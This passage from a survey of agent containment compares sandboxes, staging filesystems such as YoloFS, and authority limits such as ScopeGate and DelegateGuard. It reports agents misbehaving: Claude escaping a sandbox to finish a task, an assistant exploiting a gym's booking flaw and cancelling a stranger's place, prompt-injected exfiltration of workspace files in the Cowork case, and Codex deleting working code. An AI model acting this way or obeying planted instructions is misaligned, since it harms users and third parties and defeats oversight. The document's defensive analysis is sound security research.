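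*Sandlock* reports that, in tests, its sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to the time needed to start a simple command. The whole command took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock and roughly 44 times as long with Docker, a widely used container system. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox. Under Docker, it ran at about 76% of its speed without a sandbox.

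The developers also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforced its rules, including attempts to read a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address, and all ten gave the intended result. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but they didn't test Sandlock against a determined attacker. Sandlock shares the host's kernel, and its developers recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers.

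Common programming tools ran unmodified under Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders. This access extends the permitted area beyond the project, because other programs on the host also use folders such as `/tmp`.

SideKernel, which Prasakis built for Macs, uses a microVM and is designed mainly for convenience. One command starts it with the current folder mounted. It copies in the user's Claude Code plugins and custom instructions but keeps Claude's login credentials outside the microVM. If the agent needs another file from the host, the user has to approve the transfer.

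Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests of features related to the problems in the survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The tests checked whether a feature existed, not how well it worked or how secure it was. Prasakis designed and ran the tests and developed one of the products, a source of bias that the paper acknowledges. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

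Several of SideKernel's conveniences weaken the agent's isolation from the host. The automatic mount lets the agent read, change or destroy anything in the current folder. If a program in the microVM starts a network service, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the host, so a malicious agent could present the user with a harmful service. Prasakis accepts both risks to make the software easier to use.

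Another command saves installed packages and settings so they reappear in later sandboxes. This spares the user from setting everything up again, which was one of the main complaints in the survey. It also makes the environment less disposable, because a harmful change could be saved along with the useful ones.

### If the boundary fails

An obvious objection is that boundaries can fail, and capable models have sometimes got past limits that their developers expected to hold.

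Anthropic's engineers accept this, and mention that Claude has left a sandbox to finish a task. They therefore combine several defences so that a failure in one doesn't expose everything. They limit what the environment allows, train the model to avoid harmful actions, inspect material from outside, and restrict what each tool can do. The strictest limits should also suit the product's users, since a developer may notice a dangerous command that an office worker would approve.

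They also recommend building on mature components. In their experience, established hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up, and the flaws appeared in the software Anthropic had written around them. Security researchers have attacked the established tools for much longer than AI agents have existed. Anthropic's experience is useful evidence, but it comes from one company's products, and an unnoticed failure would look the same as a boundary that held.

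Engineers sometimes limit the risk by withholding a model. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great, but it expected to release similarly capable models more widely as safeguards improved and critical systems became harder to attack.

Microsoft's team argues that better models will make mistakes less often but won't reduce the harm a mistake can do, because that depends on what the agent can reach. This is a good reason to limit the agent's environment, even imperfectly. An agent with no boundary has all the access of the user who started it, so it doesn't need to bypass any restrictions to do damage.

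## The case for holding an agent's changes back until someone accepts them

A sandbox leaves the workspace open to the agent, but staging can protect it. The agent works on a private layer over the real files, and someone decides afterwards which changes to keep. Accepting changes commits them to the real files, and until then the user can discard everything.

The case for staging is strongest when nobody can predict what an agent will do. Rules written beforehand will then block some useful work or allow some harm, but after the run someone can review exactly which files changed.

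*One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) gives an example of harm that access rules can't express. A program has permission to replace a file with a compressed version, but it writes a file with no useful data, which amounts to deleting the original. The permission was correct, and only the contents of the new file show that something went wrong. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet needs the same kind of permission and can misuse it similarly.

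Staging also gives the user more information when deciding whether to approve. A permission prompt typically shows a command, such as one that builds a project, and looks the same even if a component of the project contains a malicious script. A review after the command has run shows which files it changed.

While the changes remain in the layer, the layer is the permitted area, B. All of the agent's file changes go there, so the run is bounded, and deleting the layer leaves the host as it was. Unlike a workspace, the layer contains none of the user's own work.

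### Reading the real files and writing to copies

Sun and colleagues built a one-way isolation system for Linux, similar to the Featherweight Virtual Machine on Windows, and worked out in detail how to merge a program's changes back into the host. They wanted to let people try untrusted software on their real files and settings, which are hard to reproduce exactly inside a virtual machine.

The system redirects writes to private copies. Blocking every write would have been simpler, but most programs would fail because they rely on the files they save being there later. For a directory, the system copies only the list of entries, which still point to the original files. The program works with a combined view in which the private versions override the originals.

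Afterwards, the user gets a summary of the changed files and can open them in ordinary programs before deciding whether to accept the changes. In 2003, Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar described an earlier version as providing "play" and "rewind" buttons for untrusted software.

In one test, Sun and colleagues altered a photo album program so that it also added a key to the file that controls who can log in. They spotted the change easily in the summary and discarded the run. In another, they installed the Mozilla browser in the wrong directory, saw from the summary that it had filled a system folder with files, and discarded the installation. They then installed it in the right place and committed the result. The photo album test is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the researchers had planted the attack and knew what to look for.

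The system slowed two everyday utilities by 3–12% and a file-heavy benchmark by 18%. *Alcatraz* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2009) paired it with a version that people can run without administrator rights. That version slowed the same utilities by 30–80%. Alcatraz also lets users export chosen files to a separate directory, so they can keep some results without changing the originals.

### Three files and a conflict

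Suppose a folder contains `budget.txt` and `quotes.txt`. The budget allows 300 for travel, 500 for a hotel and 200 for food. A user asks an agent to reduce the travel cost and tidy the folder.

At 10:00 the agent reads the budget and lowers travel to 250. It then deletes `quotes.txt` and creates `summary.txt`, which gives the new total as 950. At 10:05, before the agent has finished, the user opens the real budget and raises food to 260.

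| File | On the host | In the private layer | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `budget.txt` | Travel 300, hotel 500, food 260 | Travel 250, hotel 500, food 200 | The layer's version |
| `quotes.txt` | The original file | A record of the deletion | No file |
| `summary.txt` | No file | "Total: 950" | The layer's version |

If the user discards the changes, the system deletes the layer. The budget keeps the user's new figure for food, `quotes.txt` is still there, and no summary exists.

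Accepting the changes is harder because copying the layer's budget over the real one would set food back to 200 and lose the user's edit. The system therefore has to check whether a commit is still safe.

Sun and colleagues considered several tests. Let T_i stand for everything the program did inside the layer, and T_h for everything that happened on the host during the same period. R and W are the sets of files that each of them read and wrote. The strictest test, noninterference, requires that neither side wrote anything the other side read or wrote:

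- R(T_i) ∩ W(T_h) = ∅
- R(T_h) ∩ W(T_i) = ∅
- W(T_i) ∩ W(T_h) = ∅

This test is easy to understand but rejects some harmless commits. If the user had finished editing the budget just before the agent first opened it, the test would still report a conflict, even though the agent had worked from the latest version.

Databases often use a looser test, serialisability, which requires only that the result match what would have happened if one side had finished its work before the other began, in either order. Under this test, if the agent edits a file that the user has deleted on the host, a system could treat the agent's work as having come first. The file would then disappear, even though the user had just reviewed and accepted the agent's version.

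Sun and colleagues therefore allow only the order in which the host's changes come first. A commit must have the same result as if the program had done all its work in one instant at the moment of the commit. For every file *f* that the program read, the system checks that:

*last change to f on the host < first read of f in the layer*

Linux already stores the time of each file's last change, so the system doesn't have to monitor everything else on the computer.

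The budget fails the test because the user changed it five minutes after the agent read it. The other two files cause no conflict, as long as the user hasn't created or deleted anything with the same names. The user can discard the run, repeat it or resolve the conflict by hand.

Sun and colleagues expect a repeated run to have the same effect in most cases. This is reasonable for an ordinary program but less certain for an agent, which may choose different steps the second time. But if the second run works as intended, the agent will start from the user's figure for food and write the correct total, 1,010.

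Software can also attempt the merge. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that compares the original file, the host's current version and the agent's version. In the example, the agent changed only the travel line and the user changed only the food line, so the merged budget keeps both edits. But `summary.txt` still gives the total as 950. The test based on reading times avoids this error by reporting a conflict, because the agent calculated the total from figures that later changed.

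Zhao's system can check the merged files before committing them, for example by compiling the code. In tests, it caught all ten conflicts in which two agents had changed the same lines and all ten in which edits to different lines broke the code. But someone has to supply a suitable check, and few people would write one for a travel budget.

The reading-time test also has a gap, because it treats an ordinary edit as a read followed by a write but doesn't count a complete replacement as a read. If an agent replaced a file without opening the old version, the test would allow the commit, which would erase anything the user had added in the meantime.

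### How YoloFS stages an agent's work

Zhong and colleagues designed the YoloFS filesystem for agents. It sits on top of the host's entire filesystem, so it also stages changes outside the project folder. The agent's commands run inside YoloFS and cannot directly access the real files.

Some earlier staging systems, such as OverlayFS in Linux, keep changed files in a second directory tree that mirrors the original. Renaming a large file then means copying all of it, even though its contents haven't changed. YoloFS avoids this by storing contents and paths separately:

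- The contents of new and changed files go into one flat directory, where each file has a number.
- A map in memory links each path to a numbered file, to a file at its original location, or to nothing if the agent deleted it. Renaming a file changes only this map.
- A journal on disk records every change to the map.

In the budget example, the map would link `budget.txt` to file 1, `quotes.txt` to nothing and `summary.txt` to file 2. When the agent finishes, a command-line tool replays the journal and lists the overall changes. The user can commit them, discard them or leave them staged for later. YoloFS does not let the agent commit its own work.

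Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems and describe no check for edits the user makes during a run. A commit as they describe it would replace the user's budget with the agent's and set food back to 200. The review compares the agent's files with the host's current ones, so a careful user might notice the overwrite.

Sun and colleagues' system shows only the combined result of a run. By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and tells the agent which files that command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.

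To take a snapshot, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and starts a new generation of files. If the agent then writes to a file from an older generation, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, it replays the parts of the journal that led to that point and rebuilds the map. YoloFS uses only the current map, so normal file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

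Many filesystems erase all later states when they restore an earlier one. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* explains why this would be a mistake for agents. The user may want to see what the agent tried and abandoned, and the agent may have been wrong to go back. For example, if an agent undoes a clean-up command and then discovers that the deleted files were rubbish, keeping the later state lets it return there without running the command again.

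Snapshots can't undo the reading of a password. One-way isolation lets programs read almost anything, because Sun and colleagues set out to protect the system's integrity and not its secrets. YoloFS adds rules for each path, with five settings:

| Setting | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write-ask | Allowed | User decides |
| Read-only | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ask | User decides | User decides |
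| Deny | Blocked | Blocked |

A file follows the rule for its nearest parent folder unless it has its own rule. When a command needs the user's decision, YoloFS pauses the command, shows the path and the requested operation, and refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time. The user can save the answer as a rule, and can tighten or loosen the rules while the agent works. Because each rule applies to a path, it covers every command that tries to use that path.

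To show how these parts work together, Zhong and colleagues describe a build command that runs a malicious script. The script tries to read the user's private login key, and the user denies access. It also changes other files, but these changes stay in the layer. YoloFS reports the blocked read and the file changes to the agent, which returns to the previous snapshot and builds the project with a different component. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes.

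### Tests with hidden side effects

To test whether agents would notice such damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did something harmful. One command that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files. The agent could read the whole script beforehand in the easiest tasks, but in the hardest the command was a compiled program with no source code available.

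Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was tested with and without YoloFS and given no extra instructions to look for damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. In the other task, it decompiled the program, found the problem and asked the user what to do.

With YoloFS, the agent detected and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. For example, after the code checker deleted two files, Claude judged this unusual for such a tool and returned to the earlier snapshot. In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes but accepted them as part of the job. One involved a deployment script that copied the source folder and then deleted the original, and another involved an installer that overwrote the project's settings.

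The changes from those three tasks stayed in the layer, so a user could still have rejected them. This follows from the design, but the experiment didn't test whether people would do so. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues kept them small to make unexpected changes easier for the agent to detect, so the rate of 8 in 11 may not hold for a large project.

They also ran 112 routine tasks to see whether YoloFS got in the way. Each task involved one operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project folder.

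| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success rate. The experiment measured how often agents asked for approval, but a program stood in for the user and approved every request, so it didn't test how well people would judge them. The count also leaves out the final review, where staging puts much of the user's work.

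In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS performed like the ordinary filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Undoing only the commands that fail

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler design for agents that run unattended. The sandbox runs read-only commands immediately and blocks commands that it recognises as destructive, such as one that would erase the disk. It copies the workspace before running any other command, such as one that installs a package.

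The sandbox then checks the command's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. If the code indicates failure, the sandbox restores the copy. Otherwise, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

Yan tested ten scenarios, half ordinary and half designed to go wrong. The results cover 20 attempts in each of four categories: read-only commands, destructive commands, failed changes and valid changes. All 80 had the intended outcome. The agent used a model with about 26 million parameters, far smaller than the models in commercial coding agents.

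Copying the 250 MB workspace raised the average package installation time from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan reports a 14.5% overhead, but this increase is about 39%.

This design works well for an installation that stops halfway, but it protects much less against a command that does harm and reports success. If the code checker in the YoloFS tests returned a success code after deleting source files, Yan's sandbox would keep the deletions and throw away the backup. YoloFS would keep the old files and give the agent and the user a chance to notice the deletions.

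### After a commit

Staged changes are easy to remove until they are committed. After that, they are part of the user's files, and later work builds on them. The user wants this if the changes are good, but if the commit was a mistake, its errors can spread as other programs use the affected files.

*Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude* (Jain, Shafique and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to recover after a user moves a malicious file out of isolation. Solitude lets users discard uncommitted changes. When someone moves a file out of isolation, the system marks it and records which programs use it and what they do as a result. If the file turns out to be malicious, the user can see which files and processes it may have affected and use tools to reverse the damage selectively.

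An earlier system from the same group recorded all activity on the computer, which took a lot of storage. Widely shared files were also a problem. If an attacker changed the password file, every later login would look suspicious because it read that file. Solitude reduces the problem by tracking only files that came out of isolation. An agent's changes could still be hard to trace if the user accepts an edit to central code, since much later work may depend on it.

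*StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a system for agents that handle office documents. The system rolls back changes with inverse patches, which are edits that reverse earlier ones, for example by restoring a deleted paragraph. These patches are simplest to apply soon after the change, before the user has rewritten the same passage.

### What a reviewer can recognise

Staging protects the user only if someone recognises a harmful change before accepting it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions require "some systems expertise". The extra login key in the photo album test would stand out to an administrator, but many people wouldn't know what the file was for.

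The user can compare the old and new versions of a file, or export only the results they need. Liang and colleagues recommend opening the files with viewers that run outside the layer, because a malicious program could change the settings inside the layer and make a viewer there show false results.

They warn that a clean review doesn't prove a program is safe. A malicious program could detect the layer and behave well until someone runs it outside, so they advise people never to run it there. This advice is hard to follow with coding agents, because users usually accept an agent's code in order to run it. Aegis OS requires explicit approval for changes to build scripts and other files that programs may run automatically, but harmful code can also be in an ordinary source file.

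The three tasks in which Claude accepted the damage show that a reviewer also has to know what the user intended. Deleting the source folder after a deployment might be correct in one project and disastrous in another. Zhong and colleagues leave such cases to the user, who can judge the actual changes at the end instead of approving obscure commands throughout the run.

Replacing permission prompts with one final approval is an improvement if the user can realistically read all the changes. When a run alters hundreds of files, the user may give that approval as little attention as they gave the prompts.

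Zhao's measurements show how easily review can be lost. In 50 scripted coding tasks, asking before every change produced 860 prompts, while asking once per commit produced 50. With a one-hour lease, which lets later commits through automatically, a single approval covered all 50 commits, so 49 sets of changes reached the host without separate approval.

### Effects that bypass the layer

Staging a file is possible because the system can give the agent a private copy and postpone the real change. Network services are harder to treat this way. Sun and colleagues handled them in three ways:

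- Programs may send requests that only retrieve information, such as looking up a website's address.
- The user can redirect a connection to another isolated program. The researchers tested an upgraded web server on a different port while the original kept serving visitors.
- A proxy can hold outgoing changes until the user commits. It also has to answer later requests as if those changes had already happened, or the program may stop working correctly.

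They suggested, but hadn't built, an email proxy that would accept messages from the program and send them only after a commit. They point out that this fails if the program needs a reply before it can continue. An agent that asks a hotel for a better price would have this problem.

The distinction between retrieving information and making changes is also less reliable when an agent has access to secrets, because a request that changes nothing on a website can still contain a password in its URL.

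Zhong and colleagues say that interfaces other than files need separate protection, although they think the same principles might apply: show the effects, make them reversible where possible, and ask before doing anything irreversible. Yan also concedes that restoring a snapshot can't unsend a request. If the agent in the budget example had emailed `summary.txt` to a colleague, the user could still discard the file, but the colleague would still have the wrong total.

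## The case that limits on the host miss what the agent is authorised to do

An agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox or changing any files on the host. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (August 2026) described an Australian man who had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) pointed out that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

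The agent needed the booking system to do its job. A network rule could have allowed or blocked access to the system, but it couldn't have let the agent book a class while stopping it from removing a stranger from the waiting list. Staging the agent's file changes wouldn't have helped either, because the waiting list was on the gym's computers.

### Reach and authority

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group that publishes security guidance, uses the gym case to distinguish two kinds of limit. A sandbox limits which files, programs and services the agent can reach, while bounded authority limits what the agent may do with them. The gym agent had legitimate access to the cancellation function, but nothing restricted whose reservation it could cancel.

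Much of the fault lay with the gym, whose software should have refused the request. But someone who gives an agent a login usually can't inspect the checks behind that login. Most customers would never have found this flaw, but an agent that keeps trying different routes to its goal is more likely to find it.

In *Lambda Capabilities*, Leonard distinguishes authority from permission, which covers only direct access to a resource. The man's agent had permission to use the booking system, but its authority extended to other people's places in the queue.

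In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that "sandboxing is only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that each of those effects has to pass through a check that can refuse it. IronClaw, one of the agents they studied, sandboxes its tools when it calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server.

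One study tested IronClaw and three other open-source agents that run on users' computers and connect to messaging accounts. Each test started from a clean virtual machine, and a monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent did. NemoClaw, one of the four, runs entirely inside a container with a network filter. It stopped four of the five attacks aimed at its sandbox and wouldn't fetch arbitrary web pages. But an attacker who could chat with it could still get it to send messages to people outside the conversation, and the same attack worked on the other three agents.

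The network filter had to let NemoClaw contact the messaging service, which delivers messages to strangers as well as friends. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend filters that also restrict which accounts an agent may contact. Their results somewhat favour the attacker, because they counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries, and they mostly used the recommended default settings, which a careful administrator might improve.

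### The confused deputy

In computer science, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone else. The term dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

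The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the engineers, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy considered having it check file names, but engineers would have had to update the check whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare then added a command for switching between the two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't have passed one on.

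An agent that reads documents is in a similar position to the compiler. It acts with its user's authority, and whoever wrote the document may get it to use that authority for them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a prompt injection, hidden text that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

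David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that a language model is harder to fix than a compiler. The compiler's two jobs were in separate parts of its code, so engineers could give each part its own authority. The model receives the user's request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give it less weight, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk, and calls language models "inherently confusable".

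Models differ widely in how often planted text leads them to attempt a forbidden action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models in which the text presented such an action as a necessary part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average and the leading ones 19%, and one leading model never did. Choosing a better model therefore helps a great deal, but whoever deploys an agent can't easily tell whether a new attack will work on it.

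David C mentions a simple rule for limiting the damage, which is that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. A recruiter's agent reading a CV could then do no more than the candidate could. This is safe but makes the agent less useful, because people often want an agent to read a message and then act on it with their own access.

### When the agent chooses the file

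Ebox, a Zero Install sandbox, lets a program open only the files its user selects. This comes close to Hardy's solution, because selecting a file both identifies it and grants access to it. Leonard calls this principle "no designation without authority". It works because the person who selects the file knows what the task is for.

Suppose a user has a folder containing `march-expenses.xlsx`, `salaries.xlsx` and a letter from an accountant, and wants to send the accountant the March figures. If a mail program ran in ebox, the user would click to attach a file and select `march-expenses.xlsx`. The program would get access only to that file, so even a malicious one couldn't open `salaries.xlsx`.

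Now suppose the user tells an agent, "Send the accountant what she needs for March." The agent searches the folder, opens the letter and reads that she needs the March expenses and the salaries. It opens both spreadsheets and attaches them to an email.

The agent has stayed within its limits, since the folder is its workspace and the user gave it the mail tool. But opening `salaries.xlsx` reflected only the agent's own conclusion from the letter. The user may have expected to send the salaries, or may have forgotten that the file was there. Someone else may have written the letter to obtain the salaries. The same command would open the file in each case, so an operating system that checks the command can't distinguish these cases.

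Asking the user for approval doesn't fully restore the link. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*, an agent in Windows 11 has to request access to the user's personal files, which the user can allow once, allow always or refuse. This resembles ebox's dialog, except that the user reviews a choice the agent has already made instead of making the choice themselves. To review it properly, the user would have to read the letter and judge whether it was genuine, which was part of the work they had delegated.

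Leonard complains about phone apps that demand access to the user's address book, and suggests that the phone should ask which address book to use. An agent could likewise ask which files to send. That would make the user's choice meaningful again, but the user would have to find the files.

A better compromise in this task is to let the user choose the recipient. If the user selects the accountant from a contact list and the agent can send mail only to her, a forged letter can't redirect the files to another address. This choice is easy because the user knows who their accountant is. The agent still has to decide which files to attach.

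*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) notes that people's instructions often reveal what they would allow, and proposes that a model predict permissions from those instructions and leave uncertain cases to the user. This would work well for "send her `march-expenses.xlsx`" but less well for "what she needs for March", because the user has left the agent to decide what she needs.

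### A permitted address

The Cowork case shows how much one network rule can permit. Claude uploaded workspace files to an attacker through an address that the sandbox had to allow. The address belonged to Anthropic's own service, which also lets customers upload files to their accounts. The hidden instructions came with a key to the attacker's account, and Cowork's network proxy checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

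Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly while the files were leaving. Its engineers had thought of the approved list as a filter on destinations, but they concluded that each entry is better understood as granting every function available at that address.

The fix checks whose account a request would use. A proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued for that Cowork session. Anthropic's servers couldn't have done this check, because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program.

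Developers face a similar gap when they give an agent tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the values it supplies, such as the amount of a refund or the account receiving it.

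To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model's output as a request to send a shop's earnings to an attacker's account. LangChain checked that the tool existed and that the request had the right format, then changed the account in a simulated payment system. The demonstration doesn't show how often real shops are exposed, since developers can add checks and a payment service may have its own.

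### Stores that several agents can write to

Shared storage can also let an agent affect more than its sandbox appears to allow. Users who distrust each other can share Zero Install's cache because a helper checks every entry against its digest.

Many stores that agents use have no such check, and any agent with access can leave text or files for the others. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how such a store can connect agents that are otherwise isolated from each other.

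Adding digests would solve only part of the problem. In Zero Install, the feed specifies the contents of a program before anyone downloads it. Nobody can specify beforehand what an agent's notes should contain, because the agent hasn't written them yet. A digest could show that the notes had not changed since the agent wrote them, but they might have been harmful from the start.

### Narrower credentials and functions

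Supporters of environmental limits can accept all of this but argue for more precise limits. Anthropic and CoSAI both recommend checks outside the model that cover functions and accounts as well as addresses.

Keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox is a good start, because the agent has no copy to leak. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with reduced access for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's login.

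CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends tokens that last only seconds or minutes and cover a single task. Each decision should consider who is acting and for whom, what action they want to take, on which resource, and under what conditions. In its main example, an agent processes a company's invoices. It can read invoices and purchase orders but can't change them. It can make a payment on its own only if:

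- the agent is acting for an analyst in the accounts department
- the amount is no more than 5,000
- the supplier is on an approved list
- the company's risk score for the request is below 70.

Larger payments need a person's approval. If a fake invoice deceived the agent into trying to pay an unknown supplier, the payment system would block the payment.

Mellafe Zuvic built a similar check, ScopeGate, which compares the values in each request with lists and limits set by the operator. It refuses the request if anything is missing or wrong. The model must not help write the lists, since an attacker who misled the model could then change the limits too. ScopeGate refused the payout request that LangChain carried out. It also blocked all 48 requests designed to slip past it and all 29 unauthorised attempts by an AI attacker that saw the reasons for each refusal. An earlier version let through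 a payment whose amount was not a number, so even a short list of rules needs testing.

Agents also pass work to other agents. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), an agent summarising a confidential contract hands the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a clause instructing the reader to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because it gave the second agent permission only to return text to the user. An agent can pass on some or all of its permissions, but it can't add any. Writing to shared memory also requires permission, and data that an agent reads from there keeps its sensitivity label.

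Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two models on 45 tasks with planted instructions. One model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 tasks and the other in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. This is strong evidence for putting the check outside the model, at least when the forbidden destination is clear.

### What the agent still has to judge

More precise limits work best when someone can state the forbidden action as a rule. The accountant example shows what happens as the rules get narrower:

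| Limits on the agent | Salaries sent to a stranger | Salaries sent to the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| It can read the folder and use the mail service | Possible | Possible |
| It can also send mail only to the accountant | Blocked | Possible |
| It also can't send anything labelled as payroll data | Blocked | Blocked, even if she needs them |

Under the second set of limits, the agent decides whether the accountant should have the salaries. Under the third, whoever wrote the rule has already decided, perhaps without knowing about this task, and the rule works only if the file is labelled correctly.

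Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If an agent may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can't prevent a leak there. In a separate set of 90 longer runs, DelegateGuard reduced the rate of leaks from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend adding checks on content, and say that DelegateGuard can't infer a user's intent or repair a policy that grants too much.

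The invoice agent has the same problem. It could pay 4,900 to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived and still meet every condition. It could also make several such payments, each below the limit. CoSAI suggests watching for unusual patterns, but this may reveal the problem after some of the money has gone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in existing methods.

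A company can employ people to write and maintain these rules, but most users of personal agents have to do this themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that they have to judge consequences such as spending, publishing or deletion, which the tools' technical names don't describe. It proposes letting people set rules for these consequences. Someone could let an agent read mail freely, require it to ask before spending money and forbid it to delete anything. The system would apply these rules across every tool. Such rules are much easier to understand, but the system has to classify each tool correctly, and a rule about sending mail still wouldn't determine whether the agent should attach the salaries.

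Commercial products often leave this judgement to a second model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents, which tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Users couldn't always control these guardrails. A second model may well notice that it is odd to send salaries to an accountant who asked about March. But it has to infer the user's wishes from much the same request and letter as the first model, and a convincing forgery could mislead both.

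## Whether the places an agent will change can be known in advance

The PortableApps.com Launcher can restore a host because a packager has listed what the program will touch. Nobody can write a complete list for an agent that composes its own shell commands. People who rely on sandboxes answer that they don't need one, because the sandbox confines the agent whatever it tries. Zhong and colleagues, however, conclude from their study of agent failures that policies set in advance are poorly suited to agents.

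A system can enforce a boundary without predicting what an agent will change, but choosing a boundary that leaves the agent room to finish its task requires that prediction. The disagreement is therefore partly over the factual question of how often an agent needs to change only places that someone could sensibly have listed beforehand.

### Fixed and chosen write sets

A packager can list a portable program's changes because the program's code doesn't vary from run to run. The list may have gaps, but the missing changes can be found in the code, and a corrected list holds for every copy of that version. The program may also write to unlisted places that the user chooses, as when someone saves a letter to the desktop.

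An agent's harness keeps its own files in known folders. The other places an agent writes to depend on the task, what it reads along the way, and the commands it composes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a chart of monthly sales to a report. The agent writes a script that needs a plotting library, which the user's computer already has. A colleague makes the same request on a computer without the library, so the script fails and the agent installs it. The installation also replaces an older component that another program on that computer uses.

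| Place | Library present | Library missing |
|---|---|---|
| The report's folder | Script, chart and edited report | Script, chart and edited report |
| The user's shared package folder | No change | The new library and a newer version of the older component |
| The package manager's cache | No change | Downloaded copies of both |

If the permitted area, B, is the report's folder, only the run on the user's own computer is bounded. The agent could also have put the library in a private folder inside the project, or drawn the chart without it, and the request doesn't determine which it will do. A portable charting program would leave no such choice, because its packager would already have put the library in the program's folder.

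Repairs of this kind sometimes go wrong. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the entire toolchain, the set of programs that compile code.

A single sentence in a file can also change what an agent writes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the old instructions, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. After the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the existing code, Codex did not do this in any run. Claude Code didn't do it with or without the added sentence, so which files were changed also depended on the agent.

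Runs differ even when the request, the code and the agent stay the same. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code ten times on each version of each task. The run that used the most input text typically used about 2.5 times as much as the run that used the least, and the number of files read varied even more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which runs with the same setup diverged within the first few percent of their text. Neither result shows how much the write sets differed, since two runs can read different files and still make the same edit.

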